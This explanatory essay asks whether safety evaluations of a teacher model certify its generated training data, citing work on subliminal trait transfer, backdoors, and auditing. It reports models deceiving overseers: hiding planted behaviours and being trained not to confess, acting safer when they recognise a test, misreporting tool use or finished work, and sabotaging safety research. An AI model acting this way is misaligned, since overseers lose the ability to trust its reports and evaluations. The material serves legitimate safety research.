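# Whether Behavioral Evaluations of a Model Can Certify the Data It Generates as Safe

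## Training models on other models' outputs, and the claim to be tested

Synthetic data is text that one language model writes and a developer then uses to train another. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The practice spread because it is cheap. In March 2023, a group at Stanford University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $500 and got a passable assistant, which they named Alpaca. Synthetic datasets have since grown much larger. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models and the pipelines that produced roughly ten trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) for their pretraining.

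A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can learn more than the skill the developer wanted, and may pick up the teacher's bad habits. A careful developer therefore tests the teacher first, and if it does well on the safety tests, its text seems safe to train on. This reasoning uses the teacher's test results to judge both the text and the student, but evidence about one of the three is not automatically evidence about the others.

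### From a teacher's answers to a student

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, a particular set of weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Developers then turn it into an assistant, largely by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the weights to make example responses more probable given their prompts. Two models share a base model when both started from the same weights. When experimenters start from a finished chat model, as they often do, "base model" means that chat model.

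*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents one full pipeline. The developers collected prompts in mathematics, programming, science and ordinary chat, plus roughly 90,000 prompts on safety. Other companies' models wrote many of the answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote up to sixteen solutions to each problem in a set of Python problems, and the developers kept the solutions that passed test cases from GPT-4.1. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts, so Olmo 3 learned to handle dangerous requests partly from R1's responses. The developers then filtered out examples with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other AI developers, or reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. They trained the 7-billion-parameter student on about 2.27 million examples.

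All of those filters act on something a person or program can find in an individual example. Developers sometimes count such filters as a safety measure. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Writer whose post-training data is entirely synthetic, lists its quality checks under "data-level safety" on the grounds that they remove looping or off-task behavior "before the model can learn it".

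### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. Its forms differ a lot in what information about the teacher they use for training. Here, c is the prompt and the text so far, q(a | c) is the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and π(a | c) is the student's.

The simplest form is SFT on sampled text. The teacher writes a response, and at each position training lowers −log π(y | c), where y is the token the teacher produced. This needs only the text, so it works even when the teacher belongs to another company and is available only through a paid API.

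A developer with fuller access can train on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Training then minimizes −Σ q(a | c) log π(a | c), summed over every token a in the vocabulary. The probabilities show which other tokens the teacher might have chosen and how likely each was. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that these "soft targets" convey more than a single label does. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to compute an arbitrary numerical function, then trained students on its responses to unrelated prompts. A student trained only on the sampled words learned the format of the answers but nothing measurable of the function, while one trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position could account for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs.

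In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher only assigns probabilities to each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. One common measure of the gap is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a | c) log [π(a | c) / q(a | c)], where π and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token a in context c. The student gets correction in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which would never come up in a clean answer written by the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had students continue ordinary documents while a teacher with an implanted fondness for some animal scored the continuations. The students still acquired the fondness, even though they had written the continuations themselves and the text had been screened for the animal.

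Real pipelines mix these forms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an "alignment teacher" on filtered conversations from an open-weights model, then using on-policy distillation from several teachers. The alignment teacher was therefore itself a student, and a test of it would come only after it had trained on the open-weights model's outputs.

Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The adapted version of a weight matrix W₀ is W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the "rank") and α scales the change. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 add-on has 65,536. With a lower rank, training can change the model in fewer directions.

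### What a behavioral evaluation measures

A behavioral evaluation gives a model prompts or tasks and scores its responses or actions, without looking inside the model. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a typical one in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They gave each of several models 300 safety prompts. Three language models judged every answer safe or unsafe, and five people also judged answers without knowing which model had written them. On a prompt about making a quick buck, one model suggested selling unused items online and another suggested scamming people. The language-model judges marked 2.0% of the first model's answers and 33.7% of the second's as unsafe. By majority vote, the human judges marked 3.3% and 38.0% as unsafe.

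The first model would probably pass and the second would not, though the developer sets the threshold. The score is a rate measured on those prompts under those conditions. How well it predicts behavior on other prompts depends on coverage, the share of relevant situations that the evaluation samples.

### The claim as three inferences

What developers worry about is a trait: a stable tendency, such as a preference, a habit or a readiness to cause harm. A dataset carries a trait if a student trained on it shows the trait more than a matched student trained on similar data from a teacher without it. Dong and colleagues use essentially this difference as their main measure. With those words fixed, the claim that a tested teacher gives safe data comes apart into three steps:

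1. The teacher passed its evaluations, so it lacks the bad trait.
2. The teacher lacks the trait, so its data does not carry it.
3. The data does not carry the trait, so a student trained on it is safe.

We cannot reliably infer a teacher model's traits from its evaluations if it has a latent trait, meaning one it did not show in those evaluations. A trait can stay latent simply because the evaluations cover too few situations. A trigger, which is a feature of the prompt that switches a behavior on, makes this problem worse. Dubiński and colleagues built a teacher that answers in French when the prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise. An evaluation with no female names would find an ordinary English-speaking model. Dubiński and colleagues also give more worrying candidates, such as a model with a secret loyalty, which behaves well except where it can quietly advance some person's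 or government's agenda.

Showing that a teacher lacks a trait in every circumstance would not show that its data are safe, because other things also shape a dataset, including the choice of which examples to keep. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studies a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. A model scores each pair twice, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes some bias. The method keeps the pairs for which the prompt most shifts the model toward the preferred answer. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the bias, even though no biased model wrote them. Testing the original writers would not reveal the bias, because the selection introduced it.

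The last step, from the data to the student, fails if training on harmless material produces harmful behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that this happens and studies it in an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. "Drug A leads to lower blood pressure" is a forward statement, and "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A" is the same fact in reverse. For dangerous outcomes, only the reverse statements count as harmful in that world, because they answer a request for a way to do damage. A developer can delete all of these, but the model may still learn to reverse the forward statements that remain. The last step can also fail if the student's weights already have faults before training, since clean data may not remove them.

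### The owl experiment

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the result that made people doubt generated data, and *Nature* published it in 2026. They found that a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Later papers have rerun the experiment many times. One of them, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), reuses the original code and describes the steps in full.

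The experimenters create a teacher by giving a chat model a system prompt that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then ask it for something unrelated to owls. A typical prompt, reported by Feng and colleagues, supplies the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each and no other text. Their owl teacher continued with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) includes a sample in which a Gemma owl teacher mostly repeats the numbers from its prompt in a different order.

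A filter discards any completion that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, each teacher wrote 30,000 completions, and 10,000 were used for training after filtering and trimming. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher, never sees the system prompt about the animal, and trains on the number lists by SFT. A control student trains the same way on numbers that the same model wrote without the animal prompt, which separates the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training on numbers. The experimenters then ask both students to name their favorite animal, phrasing the question in many ways. "Preferring owls" means only that the student names owls more often than the control does.

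The students came to prefer owls. The original paper also reported transfer of misaligned behavior, and transfer through code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. The unsafe model in Dong and colleagues' 300-prompt test became unsafe in the same way, by training on 40,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to be evil. The model that scored 2.0% learned from a teacher without that instruction.

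The size of the effect varies widely. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. A Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. Some Qwen students named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

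Part of the variation comes from the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each rank and rejected the conclusion in that title. Full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait, but it needs far more data. After training on the same 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a rank-1 LoRA student 87%. So whether a dataset transfers a trait depends partly on how a model is trained on it, and a developer who sees no transfer with one recipe has not shown that the next user of the data will see none.

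A shared base model also matters, but transfer can occur without one. In the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues later found rarer and much weaker transfer between small models that differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students trained on a biased teacher's numbers beat every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those that did. With different starting weights and data order, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Researchers still disagree about why training on lists of numbers can transfer a bias.

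None of this involved a teacher that had passed a relevant test. An owl-loving teacher would fail even a one-question test about its favorite animal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, measured such preferences for four animals, including owls. The model named its assigned animal 98% of the time with the system prompt in place, compared with 5% under its default prompt.

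The two figures come from the same weights, so a tester could evaluate the right model in the wrong configuration. A developer who evaluated the model under its default prompt and then generated data under a different one would have a clean result for a configuration that wrote none of the data. The test has to cover the teacher under the prompt used to generate the data. It also has to include questions about animals, which an ordinary safety suite has no reason to include.

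A developer can try to show that a dataset carries no bad trait by testing the teacher, or by reading the data and removing whatever looks wrong. The owl experiment undermines trust in the second method, because the data still carried the trait after a filter had removed everything but numbers. The experiment is not evidence against testing the teacher. Such evidence would require a teacher that transmits a trait despite passing a competent test for it, run under the same prompt used to generate the data.

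## What a passed evaluation shows about the model that was tested

Suppose a developer tests the teacher under the same system prompt it will have when it generates the data, which avoids the wrong-configuration mistake in the owl example. The teacher answers 1,000 safety prompts and the judges find no bad response. This result supports an upper limit on how often the teacher fails on prompts like the ones in the test, but it doesn't show that the teacher lacks the bad trait.

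### The limit that a clean test sets

Let p be the probability that the teacher fails on a prompt picked at random. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result is very unlikely when p is large, so it counts as evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p where the chance of a clean result drops to 5%:

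(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p after n clean tests is about 3/n.

If a teacher model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A teacher that fails 0.3% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts, and if it then wrote a million training examples, about 3,000 of them would be bad. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of about 100,000 responses, which has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%. A sample of that size with no failures is therefore still consistent with about 30 bad responses in a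 million.

Rare triggers are harder to catch. If one prompt in 100,000 sets off a behavior, 1,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, yet a dataset built from a million prompts would include about ten. The developer would need some 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger once. (Whether a student would learn the behavior from ten examples is a separate question.)

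A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in one part of a model's use. If a persona setting accounts for 2.5% of that use, about 25 of the 1,000 tests will fall in it. Even if the model passes all 25, solving (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 11% on its failure rate in that persona. If the developer later generates a whole dataset in that persona, this higher limit applies, and it allows more than 110,000 bad examples in a million.

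All these numbers assume that the judges catch every failure. If they catch 60%, the limit after 1,000 clean tests rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Missing that many is realistic, based on how far the language-model judges fell short of the human ones on the safer model in Dong and colleagues' test. The numbers also assume that the tests are independent, which paraphrases of one scenario are not. If the teacher's behavior depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the wording, 1,000 prompts built from 100 scenarios count as only about 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

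### Where the test prompts come from

The limit holds for the mix of prompts that the tests sampled. To apply it to a dataset, the developer must assume that the generation prompts come from the same mix. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) state the equivalent assumption for models in public use, and note that an evaluation can miss failures when real queries are more likely than test queries to cause them.

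The two mixes usually differ. Safety evaluations across the industry consist largely of prompts that someone wrote or selected to be difficult, severe or adversarial, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A generation run may ask for a hundred thousand Python solutions instead. It can depart from the test in other ways too:

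- The teacher may work under a special system prompt that sets a format, a tone or a subject.
- It may write as a persona, or play the user as well as the assistant.
- It may carry out a long task with tools, where the test asked for a single answer.
- The sampling settings may differ. A test often takes one answer per prompt, while the pipeline behind Olmo 3's Python data took up to sixteen per problem.

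The last difference matters because Jones and colleagues found that many queries the model almost always refuses still have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a harmful answer. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a test that samples one answer will miss it 99% of the time, and a test that samples sixteen will miss it about 85% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll measured how much the context matters. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the final responses. They compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use. On average, the old conversations predicted the real rates to within about a factor of three. But in six categories connected with agent work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what work the model had finished, the prediction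 errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Both sets of rates came from the same models, so the contexts are the likely cause.

An evaluation whose prompts match real use can still mispredict a model's behavior if its environment differs. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using a web-browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done. Most of the largest errors persisted, so they came from the simulated environment, including tools that behaved differently than in real use. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

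A developer who generates data chooses the generation prompts, and so can test the teacher on a random sample of them with the same tools and settings. The 3/n limit is then valid for visibly bad responses in the dataset. But passing these tests does not settle whether the teacher has the trait. The owl-loving teacher would get a perfect score, because it would only have to produce numbers. The developer therefore also needs tests that resemble the situations where the trait would do harm.

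### Planted behaviors that queries cannot find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that making more queries will not always expose a model's hidden behavior. They consider a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, trained by someone malicious who keeps a secret signing key. The trainer adds a check that treats one part of every input as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as an honestly trained version would.

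Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature, so a tester who can only send queries cannot find an input on which the altered and honest classifiers differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power. The paper also describes backdoors for certain simple kinds of model that, under stronger assumptions, remain hidden even from a tester who can read the weights.

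This rules out a general proof of safety by querying, but it has limited bearing on generated data. An ordinary prompt has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, so the planted behavior would practically never appear in a dataset unless the attacker also supplied some of the prompts. There is also no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a cryptographic check by accident. Most developers should worry more about much simpler triggers, such as a name, a topic or a kind of user, which a tester can find by thinking of the right thing to try.

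### How often auditors find planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often testers think of the right behavior to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, like flattery, show up in many conversations. Others, like a secret loyalty to a country or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, need a particular context. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

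The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a model, writing up to 25,000 tokens itself, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each model went through 16 runs with each tool. Some tools change how the agent samples text from the model. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text with no chat format. The "scaffolded" versions use a second model to write many varied inputs for the agent.

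| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, with its default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

How a model acquired its behavior affected the agents' success as much as the tool they used. Half of the models learned from documents that described the behavior, and the other half learned from chat transcripts in which a Claude model, instructed to act the part, demonstrated it. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned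 from transcripts and received the stronger training. On this group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training on another model's transcripts is distillation, so the hardest models to audit in this benchmark got their traits as a student model does from its teacher.

When the experimenters wrote scenarios aimed at a specific behavior, the models showed it more than the original Llama did, but the agents had trouble guessing what to look for. Using plain chat, they identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, they identified the deference in 41 runs and the preoccupation with animal welfare in 37, because they tended to pursue whatever the transcripts suggested. In one case, the transcripts clearly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation,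 and the agents labeled it sycophancy.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher has a hidden trait, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find the trait 35.5% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 6.7%. The chance falls to 4.5% with the best tool, and only to 8% at the success rate for the hardest models.

These success rates could underestimate or overestimate how often an audit of a real teacher would succeed. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and its budget was modest, so a current frontier model would probably do better. But the agents knew that each model had something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrowly trained behaviors may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely from ordinary training.

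### Models that recognize tests

Test prompts may miss the prompts that matter. Another problem arises if the teacher behaves differently because a prompt looks like a test.

Current models often recognize tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic as evaluation and almost 100% of traditional tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-Bench. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It also warns that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

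A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. There is less evidence on whether it does, and that evidence is more mixed. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published these figures with little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or whether the change made the model look better or worse.

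*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) directly measured how models' behavior changes when they are told they are being tested, using one environment built to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate was 57% without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a nearly fivefold drop is large, and a drop in this direction would make a model look safer in a test than it is.

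In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared behaved worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. The models were given long agent tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the scores substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. So a test can overstate a model's faults as well as hide them, and correcting for the effect would require knowing what the model thinks the test is for.

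The 3/n limit can mislead if the teacher fails at one rate when it takes a prompt for a test and at another when it does not. If it passes 1,000 tests and recognizes all of them as tests, the results limit the first rate to 0.3% but do not limit the second. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If the teacher recognizes 96% of the tests, only 40 of the 1,000 measure the second rate, and the limit on that rate is about 7%.

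It is unclear how often teacher models take data-generation prompts for tests, and nobody seems to have measured it, though the experiment would be simple. A request to solve one of ten thousand programming problems looks a lot like a benchmark, and GPT-5.2 labeled programming benchmarks as tests nearly every time. A teacher that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested might therefore behave well throughout such a run, and its data would be cleaner than its behavior elsewhere would suggest. A run that replays realistic user conversations would not have this protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

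### How much better testing helps

Serious developers aim their test prompts at likely faults instead of relying on 1,000 random ones, and this can greatly improve the odds of finding a fault. If ordinary prompts set off a behavior once in 100,000 tries and targeted prompts do so once in 100, about 300 targeted prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Targeting also has some support from practice. After incidents with a long-running agent model, OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from the observed failures and found that better performance on those evaluations led to safer behavior in real use.

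Targeted tests are much worse at measuring how common a fault is. Williams and colleagues tested this with prompts that had previously caused failures in OpenAI's models. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half from one model to the next, those prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on the same categories. It takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count the failures. Across the GPT-5 models that OpenAI studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method also largely solves the recognition problem, at least for GPT-5.2, which labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluation, nearly the same as the 5.4%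 for real ones. It would also have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared, before that model's release.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every failure would be as common as in the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot. OpenAI also states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior just below that rate could appear about five times in a million training examples without anyone detecting it.

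Long agent tasks take more work to simulate because the simulator has to imitate tools, files and network responses. When OpenAI gave the model simulating the tools access to the original code repository and a record of earlier tool calls, a second model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) places models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, tests whether they sabotage safety research, and separately checks whether they can tell the simulation from real deployment.

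Jones and colleagues extrapolate to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. They can measure this even when no bad response has appeared, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. They convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and keep the ten queries with the highest scores. For these extreme queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Extending this line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than anyone has tested.

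Researchers tested Claude models from 2024 with queries designed to extract instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Their predictions for the single worst query were too low about a third of the time.

Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for an estimate two orders of magnitude beyond the data, and would help a developer decide whether a teacher needs more work. But the method requires the tester to name the behavior in advance, and it assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the tested ones. It also relies on risk rising smoothly from the mildest queries to the worst, and a trigger breaks that pattern. If a teacher is harmless on every prompt without a certain name and harmful on nearly every prompt with it, 900 prompts that lack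 the name will produce a smooth, low line, and extending that line won't predict what happens when the name appears.

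## Why generated data can carry a trait that no example shows

The owl experiment showed that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that show no sign of it. A bad trait that the teacher's evaluation missed could therefore reach a student even if the data consist of arithmetic or code and contain nothing a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues also explained this mathematically. When a student and its teacher start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on any subject tends to make the student more like the teacher.

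### One training step

Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from. Training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount D, to θ₀ + D, while the student's are still θ₀. For any prompt, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JD.

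Imitation means shrinking that gap. If the loss is half the squared length of the gap, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student's weights by

S = η JᵀJD

The inner product of S and D is positive when the two movements point less than 90 degrees apart:

D · S = η DᵀJᵀJD = η |JD|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student either moves partly toward the teacher or, if JD is zero, does not move. The subject of the prompt affects J, and therefore the size and direction of the step, but it cannot make the inner product negative.

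The argument also holds for language models, which train on token probabilities instead of squared gaps. The variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the original probabilities, replaces |JD|² and also cannot be negative. A student that trains on sampled tokens takes this step only on average, with a lot of noise, so a small dataset may produce no visible effect even when a larger one would.

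The argument covers one small training step by a student that shares the teacher's starting point, and it assumes the teacher has moved only a little from there. It sets no minimum size for the effect. It also assumes that the student imitates all of the teacher's answers. If a filter discards some of them, the inner product could be negative. Finally, the guarantee is about weights, and a student can move toward the teacher's weights without acquiring all of its behavior.

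### An example with two weights

An example model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its output on a number prompt is w₁ + 2w₂, so J = (1, 2). Its owl score, w₁, represents how much it favors owls. Training raises the teacher's owl score to 0.1, so D = (0.1, 0), and the teacher's number output rises to 0.1 as a side effect.

With η = 0.1, the student's first step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). Its inner product with D is 0.001, which is positive, as expected. This step raises the student's owl score from 0 to 0.01, although the student trained only on a number. Further steps take it to (0.02, 0.04), where its number output matches the teacher's and training stops. Its owl score is then a fifth of the teacher's. If the data include a second kind of prompt, with output w₁ + w₂, only the weights (0.1, 0) match the teacher on both, so the student ends up with the teacher's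 full owl score.

With only the first kind of prompt, the student's second weight moved to 0.04 even though the teacher's stayed at 0. A behavior that depends on w₂ alone would therefore appear in the student and not in the teacher. Nothing in the mathematics supports the second inference, that if a teacher lacks a trait, its data do not carry it. A behavior can also change in opposite directions in the two models. If the cat score is w₁ − w₂, the teacher's has risen by 0.1 and the student's has fallen by 0.02. If the teacher's training was a single small gradient step, then to first order this reversal cannot happen to the behavior that the step directly trained.

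The transfer also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, where its number output responds to changes as −w₁ + 2w₂, its first step toward the teacher's output is (−0.01, 0.02), and its owl score falls.

### Which tokens carry the signal

The teacher can influence the student only where its outputs differ from those of the unmodified model. Researchers have proposed two accounts of where those differences occur in a list of numbers.

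Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A language model computes scores for a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens from an internal state of only a few thousand numbers, so it cannot adjust every score independently. Whatever raises the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087" in an example from Nief and colleagues. On this account, a teacher model that favors owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student model that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to say "owl". Zur and colleagues also found that putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favor owls.

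Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) instead proposed divergence tokens, which are tokens at which teachers with different traits would choose differently. Most tokens in a list of numbers are nearly forced, like the comma after a number, but at a few positions several digits are about equally likely, and the system prompt about owls can change which one the teacher picks. Most of the transfer disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left divergence tokens out of the student's training loss, but transfer continued when they removed the entangled tokens. This fits the derivation, in which positions where the teacher's probabilities have not changed contribute nothing.

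The teacher's choice of numbers seems to carry much of the signal in some models, while the order of the numbers seems to carry most of it in others. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect.

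### What the student learns

The owl teacher is a problem for the derivation because it was given a system prompt and its weights never changed, so D is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompt works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes for each token). Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as adding a bias term, which is a kind of weight. A prompted teacher therefore behaves roughly like a model whose weights did change a little.

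To test this, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt about loving cats and measured the average change this caused in its activations on number prompts. They called this change the teacher vector.

- When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher as it wrote its numbers, the data lost nearly all power to transfer the trait.
- When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the data transferred the trait.
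- After training, the student's own activations had shifted in a direction closely aligned with the teacher vector. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference for cats.

The vector also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original model never made the model name the animal, and students trained on numbers did not acquire the preference either. Across all 16 animals, the rank correlation between the vector's effect on the original model and the students' acquired preference was about 0.75.

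Students also learned random vectors, which don't correspond to any recognizable trait. Training on a teacher's outputs can therefore change a student internally without changing anything a behavioral test would measure.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) provide independent support in *Subliminal Steering*. They created teachers by adding a trained vector directly, with no system prompt. Animal preferences transferred in all four models they tried, compared with one of the four when they used prompts. When they added the vector only from a later layer onward, the student's activations also changed most in later layers. They also froze a model and trained a single vector to reproduce the teacher's number lists. This vector was closely aligned with the one that had produced the lists, so the lists contained a fairly precise record of the original vector. But this recovery failed on data from prompted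 teachers.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the accounts by checking which measurements on the original Qwen model matched the pattern of transfer among 30 traits. In twelve settings, three measures based on entangled tokens correlated with transfer at between −0.13 and 0.44. The effect of adding the teacher's vector correlated at between 0.35 and 0.81. Blank and colleagues also object to entanglement as a full explanation because a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favorite animal, though it might if training had merely made the word "cat" more likely.

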